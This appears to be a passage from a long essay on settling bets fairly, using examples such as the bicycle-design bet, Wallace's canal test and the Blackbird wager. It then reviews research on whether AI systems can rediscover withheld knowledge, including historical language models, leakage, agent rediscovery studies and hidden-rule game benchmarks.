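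Both sides have to name a probability to measure how far they disagree. Suppose Habryka says 90% and his opponent says 40%. If they set the odds at the midpoint, 65%, Habryka stakes $650 against his opponent's $350. Habryka then expects to gain 0.9 × 350 − 0.1 × 650 = $250, and his opponent expects to gain 0.6 × 650 − 0.4 × 350 = $250. If each staked $500 instead, Habryka would expect to gain $400 and his opponent only $100.

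However, splitting the difference gives both of them a reason to lie. If Habryka says 70% but believes 90%, the odds move to 55%, he stakes $550 against $450, and his expected gain rises to $350.

In *Even Odds*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant worked out a rule that removes this temptation by also changing the size of the bet. As one of his readers summarized it, each side pays the other the square of their surprise, multiplied by an agreed maximum. Suppose the maximum is $500, Habryka puts his chance of success at 90%, and his opponent puts it at 40%. If Habryka succeeds, he is surprised by 0.1 and pays 0.01 × 500 = $5, while his opponent is surprised by 0.6 and pays 0.36 × 500 = $180, which leaves Habryka $175 ahead. If he fails, he pays $405 and receives $80, which leaves him $325 behind. Each side expects to gain $125 if both report honestly. If Habryka says 70% instead, his expected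 gain falls to $105.

The rule has drawbacks. One person who used it in a betting thread reported that two prominent members gave up on it because their bets came out much smaller than expected. Another reader pointed out that the two sides could make a second bet with their remaining money, which would give them a reason to misstate their probabilities in the first bet.

### When the judge makes mistakes

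Odds measure what people expect the verdict to be, and the verdict can be wrong. Suppose a capable challenger passes 80% of the time and an incapable one passes 30% of the time, perhaps through luck or a lenient judge. If someone thinks there is an even chance that the challenger is capable, the chance of a pass is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%. Capable challengers account for 40 of those 55 percentage points, so a pass raises the estimated chance that the challenger is capable from 50% to 40/55, or about 73%.

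| Chance of being capable, before the bet | After a pass | After a fail | Challenger's expected gain at $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 7% | −$100 |
| 40% | 64% | 16% | $0 |
| 50% | 73% | 22% | $50 |
| 90% | 96% | 72% | $250 |

The challenger breaks even at a 40% chance of being capable, because the bet pays on the verdict and some incapable people pass. An opponent who put that chance at 45% would expect to lose money, even though they thought the challenger was probably incapable. If both sides want the break-even point to be 50%, the challenger would stake $550 against the opponent's $450.

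The bottom row also shows why a loss might not have changed Habryka's mind. Someone who starts out 90% sure he is capable should still be 72% sure after he fails a test this unreliable.

Extra judges help if their mistakes are independent. With three judges and a majority vote, a capable person would pass about 90% of the time and an incapable one about 22%, so a pass would raise the estimated chance that someone is capable from 50% to 81%. But three experts looking at the same drawing could easily share a mistake, as experts did for decades when explaining why a bicycle stays up.

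### Why nobody could settle the bicycle bet

Habryka and his opponent discussed using an expert and a checklist, but Habryka started work before they had arranged either. *'Operationalizable' questions* recommends checking the wording of a question with the "clairvoyance test" of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could give it a definite answer. A clairvoyant could say whether someone will ride a homemade bicycle for a kilometre before Sunday evening, but not whether Habryka will "understand" a bicycle until the two sides have defined the word.

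The choice of evidence made the problem worse, because drawings leave things out and the bettors had no rule for omissions. If a drawing shows spokes but doesn't indicate that they must be tight, Habryka may not have known this, or may have thought it too obvious to write down. The videos could help only if he happened to mention it, which is probably why it was hard to tell whether they contained enough detail.

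Habryka's rule about forgiving faults that assembly would reveal was reasonable for his claim, but it meant that judges had to imagine an assembly that never took place. For example, the rule seems to forgive a chain drawn around both wheels, but two fair judges could disagree about whether a builder who noticed the mistake would then work out where the chain should go. Letting a builder try for a month in a workshop would have settled the question.

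Bettors can sometimes settle a vague bet by finding a judge later. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, the bettors found they had not defined "regularly sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide. An arbiter can investigate what restaurants sell, but one for the bicycle bet would have had only the drawings and videos as evidence, even after defining "understand". The bicycle bettors also had no rule about who should win if the evidence was unclear, so annulling the bet was the natural choice.

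### Wallace and the flat Earth

In 1870, Alfred Russel Wallace, co-discoverer of natural selection, took a bet with a much clearer test. John Hampden, who believed that the Earth is flat, had offered to bet up to £500 that nobody could show a convex railway, river, canal or lake. According to Law Gazette, £500 then would be about £75,000 today.

Wallace describes the test in his autobiography, *My Life* (1905). He used a straight, six-mile stretch of canal in Norfolk with a bridge at each end. He set a telescope on one bridge, 13 feet 3 inches above the water, and hung a sheet with a black band at the same height on the other. Halfway between the bridges, he put up a pole with a red disc at that height and another disc four feet lower. The upper disc would cover the band if the Earth were flat, but would appear about five feet above it if the Earth were round, after allowing for the way air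 bends light.

Before the test, Wallace showed a diagram of the two possible views to Hampden, Hampden's referee William Carpenter, and the magazine editor John Henry Walsh. All three agreed that it showed what they should see in each case. In the test, the disc appeared well above the band. Carpenter signed a sketch of the view as correct, but said it proved nothing because the telescope had no cross-hair and Wallace had not levelled it. Wallace had borrowed a surveyor's level, which gave the same result. Carpenter looked through it and announced that his side had won, while Hampden declined to look at all.

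Wallace's demonstration was well designed. Hampden had chosen the canal, and Scientific American's *Wallace's Woeful Wager* explains that an earlier flat-Earth lecturer had "proved" the canal flat by sighting from eight inches above the water, where light bends enough to mislead. Wallace's higher line of sight avoided most of this error. His mistake was to accept Carpenter as a referee. He had asked for someone who did not know Hampden personally and who held a public position, such as an editor, author or engineer. Carpenter was an author, but his book argued that the Earth is flat, and he had financial ties to Hampden.

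The signed agreement, reprinted in Scientific Opinion's *The Convexity of Water Painfully Demonstrated* (1870), said that the two referees would appoint an umpire if they disagreed. They did disagree, and Carpenter refused to take any further part. Fortunately for Wallace, Hampden agreed to let Walsh decide. Walsh was a much better judge, since he had no stake in the shape of the Earth and had settled many bets before, and he decided for Wallace without hesitation. If the agreement had named the umpire, Carpenter could not have blocked a verdict.

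Walsh was also holding the money, and he told Hampden when he planned to pay Wallace. Hampden demanded his £500 back, but Walsh paid Wallace anyway. In 1876 the Queen's Bench Division ruled in *Hampden v. Walsh* that the wager was void and that Hampden could recover his deposit because he had asked for it before Walsh paid it out. The judges rejected the argument by Walsh's lawyer that Hampden and Wallace had agreed to test a scientific question, saying that Hampden's object had been "to back his own opinion".

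Wallace had promised to cover any such loss, so he had to repay the money. Hampden also libelled him for more than fifteen years. The lawsuits and the settlement cost Wallace considerably more than the £500 he had won.

### A physicist against a land yacht

In 2021 Derek Muller, who runs the YouTube channel Veritasium, bet the physicist Alexander Kusenko $10,000 about Blackbird, a wind-powered vehicle whose wheels turn a large propeller that pushes air backwards. Muller had driven it and believed it could travel straight downwind faster than the wind for as long as the wind kept blowing. Kusenko thought this was impossible. He believed Blackbird had picked up speed in a gust and was still coasting when the wind dropped.

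Vice's *A Physicist and a YouTuber Made a $10,000 Bet Over the Laws* reports that Muller and Kusenko's written agreement let Muller use a model that worked on the same principle as Blackbird, and counted a successful model as sufficient evidence about Blackbird itself. The agreement also required a wind that did not change over time or with height, according to Carpineti (2021), in *A Youtube Video Has Led To A $10,000 Wager On The Laws*. This requirement ruled out Kusenko's explanation in advance.

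A treadmill in a still room meets these conditions. To someone drifting at exactly the speed of the wind, the air feels still and the ground slides backwards, as the belt does under a cart on a treadmill. A cart that holds its place on the belt is travelling as fast as the wind, and one that creeps forward is travelling faster. Another YouTuber, Xyla Foxlin, built a model that did this. Muller also sent Kusenko data from his own drive. ScienceAlert reports that Blackbird sped up over two minutes in that data and reached 27.7 miles per hour in a 10-mile-per-hour tailwind.

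Kusenko paid, but he conceded only that Blackbird could go slightly faster than the wind for short periods, which was close to what he had said at the start. Muller called the resolution "not as clean as I'd hoped".

The bet's weak point was that it may not have had a judge. ScienceAlert describes Bill Nye and Neil deGrasse Tyson, two well-known science presenters, as helping to decide who was right. But on the Veritasium page *A Physics Prof Bet Me $10,000 I'm Wrong*, Muller thanks them and the physicist Sean Carroll only for witnessing the signing. Vice reported that Muller and Kusenko each hoped the other would concede if the evidence was clear. That was enough to get the money paid, because Kusenko kept his word, but a judge could also have ruled on whether the cart could keep up its speed, which they still disputed. Muller published the agreement, Kusenko's slides and his own rebuttal,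 so outsiders can check the arguments.

Habryka's opponent also accepted a substitute for the real machine when the two agreed on 3D modelling software. But they never said what the model had to do, whereas Muller and Kusenko wrote that down beforehand.

Wallace and Muller bet on what nature does, so one sound test was enough. Even a perfect demonstration would have proved less about the bicycle, because Habryka was betting on what he could do, and a capable person can fail on a given weekend.

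### Terms for a better bet

The terms below cover level two of the claim (a design that would work) and level three (a build from shop materials). The numbers are suggestions.

| Term | Level two: a design | Level three: a build |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Three bicycle builders with no ties to either side; two votes decide | A neutral timekeeper, with a substitute named in advance |
| Evidence | At most ten pages of drawings, sizes, materials and assembly steps | The machine itself, with receipts and video of the work |
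| Standard | Eight of ten points on a list the judges hold before work starts, and no fault that two judges call dangerous | An adult rides 1 km in six minutes, turns each way without a foot down, and stops within 5 metres from 10 km/h; the pedals must drive a wheel |
| Deadline | 6 p.m. on the second day; the judges answer within two weeks | 6 p.m. on the thirtieth day; the ride follows within a week, or on the next calm, dry day |
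| Permitted aids | Paper, card, string, sticks and a calculator | Hardware-store tools and stock, except bicycle parts; a helper who lifts but does not advise |
| Forbidden aids | Bicycles, pictures of them, the internet, AI systems and advice | The same |
| Partial success | The challenger loses, and the judges publish the score | The challenger loses, and the timekeeper publishes which tests the machine passed |
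| Annulment | Illness or injury stops the work, or the judges never answer | Illness or injury stops the work, or no timekeeper turns up |
| Payment | A stakeholder who is not a judge collects both stakes first and pays on the day of the verdict | The same |

At level two, the list of ten points replaces the imagined assembly. It should concentrate on hidden faults and leave out anything a builder would notice while putting the parts together, such as where the chain goes. One point might be that the wheels have tight spokes or are solid enough not to need them, and another that one turn of the pedals moves the bicycle between three and seven metres. The challenger doesn't score any point that the pages don't mention.

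Neither bettor should help write the list, but each could send a friend who knows about bicycles, and the two friends could agree on the list with the judges in private. Partisans can do much less harm in this role than in Carpenter's, because the list is finished before anyone has seen a drawing.

The judges could also grade twenty decoy sets of plans without knowing who drew them, ten by professional builders and ten by people who had failed Lawson's drawing test. If the judges passed eight of the builders' plans and three of the others, both sides would have a rough estimate of the judges' error rates and could adjust the stakes.

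At level three, the result depends mostly on the rider's time. The pedals must drive a wheel, because otherwise the challenger could win with a running machine, which the rider pushes along with their feet. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" of this kind among the common ways a question can fail. The rider should also cover half the distance in each direction, so that a slope or a tailwind cannot help a bad bicycle pass the test.

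Unclear evidence at either level counts as a loss for the challenger. Without this rule, either side could try to escape a probable loss by arguing that the result was uncertain. The rule is hard on a capable challenger who explains things badly, so the challenger should ask for better odds. Wallace's agreement had the same rule, and gave Hampden the whole £1,000 if Wallace failed to prove his case. It allowed annulment only if one of them died before a decision, and gave extra time for bad weather.

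Paying out on the day of the verdict leaves the loser no time to demand the stake back, as Hampden did. Britain has since made gambling contracts enforceable, but many other places have not. It therefore also helps if the winnings go to a charity, as they do at Long Bets, and if each side would be happy for the other's charity to get the money.

The $500 stake would be far too small to pay for the build. It comes to about $31 an hour for a sixteen-hour weekend, but about $2 an hour for a month of eight-hour days. Since several readers of the thread were keen to see the result, they could pay the builder a fee regardless of who wins.

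## Can AI systems rediscover what has been withheld from them?

If an AI system comes up with an idea that its developers tried to keep out of its training texts, and no trace of the idea was left in them, the system must have worked it out. Researchers have mostly tried this with scientific theories and findings, not machines, so even a success would correspond only to the first two levels of the claim, a correct drawing and a design that would work.

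Early discovery programs did not already contain the laws they were looking for, so nothing had to be removed from them. One of them, BACON, which Herbert Simon and three colleagues developed, searched for laws in tables of measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how it looked for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant. For the planets, the search can start with distance from the sun, *D*, and orbital period, *P*, both measured relative to Earth's. Distance and period rise together, so the program tries their ratio, *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as distance rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. That rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies *D*²/*P* by *D*/*P* to get *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet.

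| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

BACON rediscovered Kepler's third law, as did 4 of Qin and Simon's 14 participants, who worked from the same kind of data. BACON can't have retrieved the law from memory, but both it and the participants were given the two relevant columns of data. Language models can suggest which quantities might be relevant, but the answer is usually in their training data.

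### The Einstein test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he proposed this "Einstein Test" for true artificial general intelligence at a summit in New Delhi. He defines artificial general intelligence as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

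The cutoff year greatly affects how hard the test is. In 1907 Einstein published one of general relativity's main ideas, that a person in a closed lift can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the lift is accelerating upwards. In 1911 he used this idea, the equivalence principle, to predict that gravity bends light. A model given everything in print up to 1911 would have both papers, as well as special relativity and the nineteenth-century mathematics of curved spaces. It would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which took Einstein another four years. A 1906 cutoff would be a much harder test because the model would have neither paper.

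Five researchers published a fuller procedure in May 2026. An expert committee would choose a historical breakthrough that the AI system had not seen and collect everything people knew before it. Testers would tell the system which problems puzzled scientists at the time, but not which facts turned out to be important. The system could ask for experiments, and experts would supply the results of any that were possible in that period. The system would pass if its solution was formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

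As in the Nth Country Experiment, experts supply the results, so the system never has to get an apparatus to work. The standard is also very high, since every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same knowledge and hardly anyone except Einstein got close. An AI system could fail the test and still work out how to build a bicycle, a furnace and most of the other machines people have tried to rebuild.

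### Models that stop in 1900 and 1930

A historical language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made one called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, to see whether it could rediscover quantum mechanics and relativity. The model has 3.3 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), and Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1900 text.

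Hla's prompts described phenomena that physicists of the period could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. Part of its training used an AI judge to score its answers and made high-scoring ones more likely. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), the model once suggested that light breaks into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed, however, and tended to imitate the phrasing of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

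Hla himself had doubts about the good answers, and some may have been luck. If one answer in 200 happens to sound right, someone who reads 200 answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The prompts and the judge could also have helped the model. A description of the lift contains much of the equivalence principle, and a judge that knows modern physics can reward an answer for resembling the right one. Over thousands of answers, those rewards give the model information about the theory it is supposed to discover. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a description posted on Hla's own account (mhla), states that the standard version's training data includes some text from after 1900, and presents a stricter version that excludes it.

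A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the photocopying process Chester Carlson patented in 1942. That would be much closer to reconstructing technology than rediscovering general relativity would be.

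Their early test used programming, because nobody had built a digital computer by 1930. They showed the model a few short Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In its most interesting success, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. It might have, but with 100 attempts, it could also have changed the sign by luck. Better evidence is that larger models of the same kind did slowly but steadily better.

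### How weak these models are

Historical models are far behind the best models of 2026. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM, on multiple-choice school science questions. Most have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
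|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900, the model that Hla asked to rediscover relativity, did no better than guessing on the harder school questions. Qwen3-4B did best, though it is a small model by present standards. The modern wording of such tests explains part of the gap between them. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which still left a gap of 18 points.

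Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common estimate. That comes to about 4 × 10²⁰ operations for GPT-1900 and 2 × 10²² for talkie. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same estimate gives nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 1,800 times as much computing as for talkie and more than 80,000 times as much as for GPT-1900. The Llama model is well behind the best models of 2026.

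Old text is also hard to use because software has to transcribe it from scans. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that training on text transcribed by ordinary text-recognition software provided only 30% of the benefit of training on the same texts transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI tools transcribe the scans more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts.

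Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, though no larger version of talkie seems to have appeared yet. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. An Einstein test of a model as capable as today's best would need either much more text than that or a way to learn far more from each page.

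*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that failure in a controlled historical test would teach us something profound about AI and about theoretical physics. But if today's historical models failed, we would mostly learn that they are too small. One way to check is to train a modern model of the same size and test it on new problems of similar difficulty. If it can't solve them, the historical model's failure has little to do with its cutoff. Levine and colleagues have already trained a modern counterpart to talkie, using the same design and amount of computing but text from the web. It did better than talkie on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference.

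### What gets past the cutoff

Talkie's cutoff is the end of 1930, but when asked who was US president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. It also has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. This is leakage, meaning that information from after the cutoff, or the answer itself, has reached the model. Libraries misdate some documents, and a new edition of an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch such documents, but it missed some.

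One way to look for leakage is to measure a model's surprise at a description of an event. If the model gives a description of *b* bytes the probability *p*, the surprise is −log₂(*p*)/*b* bits per byte. Surprise rises around the cutoff in talkie and TypewriterLM, as it should, but stays flat in a modern model. A few leaked facts can go unnoticed in averages like this, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. In the figures below, an answer counts as correct if it added accurate information, even if the year was wrong.

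| Model | Correct on events before its cutoff | Correct on events after its cutoff | Second figure divided by the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

If a model can recall only a fifth of the events it should, it will also fail to recall most of what leaked, so the tiny measured leakage is probably an underestimate. The last column corrects for this crudely. The corrected figures could be too low, because leaked events probably come up less often in the training text, or too high, because a model can sometimes guess extra details from the question. When Luo and colleagues also required the right year, talkie got none of the later events right and TypewriterLM about one in a thousand.

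Two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, were traced to the way libraries catalogue journals. A catalogue may list only the year a journal started, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for a document from before 1913.

A single physics journal with the same problem could ruin an Einstein test. If a model produced general relativity, its developers would have to search the training text for anything that could have given the answer away. They wouldn't need to do this after a failure, because leaked text could only have helped the model. For now, anyone would expect such a weak model to fail, and a success would raise suspicions of leakage.

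### Telling a modern model to forget

It would be much cheaper to take a strong modern model and tell it to act as if its knowledge stopped on a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models, including GPT-4o. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions about later facts and 70% of the time on words that had since changed their meaning. It worked 19.2% of the time when the question asked about something a later event had affected, rather than about the event itself. For example, a model told that its knowledge stops in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as planned. If it answers 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic.

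Models that reason at length before answering did better on this third kind of question, with success rates of about 50% for OpenAI's o3 and 70% for DeepSeek-R1. Better instructions also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On a stricter measure, this raised GPT-4o's success on the questions about consequences from 51% to 66%. Telling it only to think step by step lowered its success to 25%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought up more of what it was supposed to ignore.

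Rediscovering general relativity is most like the questions about consequences. A model pretending to live in 1911 can benefit from Einstein's equations without mentioning them. If it knows which puzzles turned out to matter and which mathematics solved them, its "guesses" will be much better than a physicist's were. The same difficulty arose for the reader who worked out the quadratic formula and couldn't tell how much faint memories had helped.

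### Taking the names away

Researchers can also disguise the question rather than alter the model's memory. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the field's technical terms, then ask language models to solve them. A model that has only memorised the usual description shouldn't recognise the puzzle.

However, the disguise has to be good, and it can also make the problem harder. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to choose which of two competing explanations from an episode in science reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. Three episodes were historical, and the researchers constructed the other two. When the quantities had their real names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary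 ones, it was right in 48%, about the rate expected from guessing.

The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time, even in disguise, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever letters are used. An Einstein test therefore can't rely on changing the names to hide relativity from a model. Without relativity, the model's score in the disguised trials falls to 17 out of 48, or 35%.

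The model's accuracy also fell on the two constructed episodes, from 83% to 25%, although it presumably hadn't read about those, so the results don't show that it only remembered the answers. Names can prompt memories, but they also convey useful information. Someone who knows that a quantity is a mass knows a great deal about how it can behave, and Einstein had that knowledge too.

### Withheld research findings

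The best models of 2026 have done much better on recent research than historical models have on old physics. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested Station, a system in which six AI agents choose their own projects, run experiments and read one another's papers. The agents used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Du and Chung gave the agents the main research questions from three recent machine learning papers, but hid the results and turned off internet access. They divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings beforehand, then counted how many the agents rediscovered.

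| Subject of the hidden paper | Findings | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How an AI player plans in a puzzle game | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Hidden structure in language models' outputs | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How small networks remember over time | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |

Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. The other two systems had a similar amount of time for experiments, and AI Scientist-v2 ran with each of the three models Station used. Much of the difference in scores therefore came from how the agents organised their work. Station requires agents to stay with a project for a minimum time and to reconsider regularly whether it is worth continuing. Without these rules, its score on the game paper fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

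Turning off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The game paper appeared in 2025, so it may have been in the models' training data. The low scores of the other systems suggest that the models couldn't recite the findings when asked, but partial memory could still have helped an agent recognise a promising result. The agents also started with a well-chosen question and, for the first two papers, with trained networks to study. For the third, they had to train their own networks, and they recovered the least. Three papers are too few to tell whether that was the reason.

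Two further tasks had no hidden paper, so the agents are less likely to have relied on memory. In one, the agents studied how one language model can pass on a preference for cats to another through only sequences of numbers. They found that this works best when the part of the second model that can change is neither too small nor too large. In the other, they halved the output of parts of the last two layers of a model that answers questions about pictures, which raised its score on a small test from 28 to 35 out of 40. Human researchers reported very similar findings in papers that came out after the agents' models had finished training. Du and Chung picked out these results by hand from everything the agents produced, so the results don't give a success rate, but they show that the agents can find things nobody had told them.

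The agents were worse at choosing what to study. One of the game paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' other proposals and scored 18 of them 1 or 2 out of 5, because they focused on details that would reveal little about the main question. The agents also tended to miss findings that required building on an earlier result, such as the fact that the player plans both forwards from its position and backwards from its goal.

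### Can language models jump?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models lack a kind of reasoning that no amount of extra text would give them. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case to predict a result, induction finds a rule that fits many cases and their results, and abduction proposes something new to explain a surprising result. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that produces a new theory.

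Zahavy's example is general relativity. By Einstein's time, Newton's theory of gravity had only one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Experiments had also confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed matches the strength with which gravity pulls it. A learner that changes its theory only to fit the data better would have had almost no reason to change Newton's. It could not have deduced the new axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks Einstein arrived at them by imagining physical experiences, such as being in an accelerating lift, and concludes that AI systems need realistic simulated worlds in which to do the same.

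He seems right that Einstein was not trying to fit the data better. But the problem that led Einstein to a new theory was available in writing. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, while in special relativity nothing can travel faster than light. A system that has only read about the two theories could notice that they conflict. It could also notice that Newton's theory doesn't explain the coincidence that inertial and gravitational mass are equal.

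General relativity is also an unusually favourable example for him. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), which develops a similar argument, discusses Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in discrete amounts, *E* = *h*ν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and *h* is a constant. This assumption had no place in classical physics, but classical physics also disagreed badly with measurements of the radiation from hot objects, so Planck did have errors to correct. If induction helped Planck, pure jumps may be needed less often than Einstein's case suggests.

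The claim about physical experience is the weakest part of the argument. It relies on one physicist's account of how he thought, which can't show that there is no other route to the same theory. Models' failures so far can't show this either. For example, researchers at MIT found that a model that predicted simulated orbits well had not learned a single correct law of gravity. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the lead author, Keyon Vafa, explains that his team asked only "have they done it so far?", not what such models are capable of.

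### Answers that nobody had written down

New mathematics avoids the problem of leakage, because a system can't memorise a proof that doesn't exist yet. In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the MIT researchers, called this a real conceptual advance. He said the system had introduced some small new abstractions instead of finding the answer by brute force, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature. Even so, the disproof is far better evidence of discovery than anything a historical model has produced, because mathematicians had failed to find it in 80 years.

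Zahavy could reply that the result is deduction, which he already expected AI to master, because it follows from the accepted axioms of mathematics. The finished proof is deduction, but finding a proof also requires thinking of ideas to try, which the axioms don't supply. The result counts against the idea that AI systems can only repeat familiar answers, but leaves open his narrower claim that language models can't come up with new axioms about the physical world.

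It also doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Companies announce the famous problems their models solve and have less reason to list the ones their models fail to solve. The record of amateur inventors has the same gap. In mathematics, though, even one success shows that a discovery of that difficulty is possible.

For rebuilding technology, the more important difference is that mathematics needs no apparatus. As King points out, mathematicians establish their claims by proof, not by physical experiment. A proof checker rejects an invalid step immediately, with little computation and no materials that wear out or need improving, whereas Saga's engineers had to fire a whole furnace to test their next idea.

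AI systems have also made discoveries using laboratory equipment. King describes Adam, a robot scientist that his team built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam formed hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots that it did not have to build, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

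## Can AI systems work out and build things in unfamiliar worlds?

The developers of historical models try to keep the answer out of the training text. Researchers can also leave a modern model as it is and put it in a world whose rules they have just made up, so it can't have read about them. Or they can let the model use anything it remembers, but require it to build something that works in a physics simulation. These last two methods can be used with the best current models, and both provide plenty of the feedback that Habryka wanted for his bicycle.

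### Invented rules

In *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) first gave models a game in which they had to work out the rules of an alien market by trying to buy things. The aliens sell nothing whose name contains a P or an M. Most models tried a few words, wrote down a rule that fitted them and stopped. The models very often began with "apple", and some decided that the aliens reject words with a double P. OpenAI's GPT-5 did much better, mainly because it ran more trials, and the others improved markedly when told how many to run.

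This market is fairly easy because about 32% of common English words contain a P or an M. If the aliens rejected only words containing a Z, which make up 1.3%, an agent that tried 20 random words would have a 77% chance (0.987²⁰) of never being refused, and so of having no sign that it had missed anything.

The same team then gave agents a simulated reactor for making thin films using invented chemicals. An agent could choose which chemical to let in, for how long and at what temperature, but could observe only the pressure and the weight of the film. In the simplest version, two chemicals react with a surface in turn. Each reaction stops once the surface is covered, so the film grows in controlled layers. In all three runs, the agent discovered this within an hour of simulated time.

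In a harder version, one reaction was slow. To complete it, an agent had to heat the second chemical from 300 to 550 kelvin and let it in for at least 40 seconds. In every run, the agent settled for a process that grew hardly any film, and a second hour didn't help. Werbrouck and colleagues then told the agents roughly how much a single layer weighs. With that figure, the agent in one of three runs found the full process. In another, the agent got faster growth but misunderstood the cause, and in the third it made no progress.

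Three runs are too few to show how much the figure helped, but it may have helped because an agent that doesn't know what a good result looks like has little reason to keep trying. The builders of Satsuma's underpowered steam launch faced the same problem.

### A game about recipes

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately perverse. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. Players read a description of the situation, choose from a list of actions, and get a score at the end, where 100 is the best possible result or an estimate of it. They play each game five or ten times. Most of the agents could use what they had recorded in earlier attempts, but the models themselves did not change.

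GemForge is the game most like rebuilding a technology. Players combine ingredients into gems, and gems into more valuable gems. They have to discover the recipes without running out of scarce ingredients. The table gives each player's best and average scores over five attempts. The agents' figures are averaged over three separate trials.

| Player | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 99.9 | 59.4 |
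| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 93.9 | 39.4 |
| Kimi K3 with EvoTest | 81.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 38.0 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 32.1 | 12.4 |

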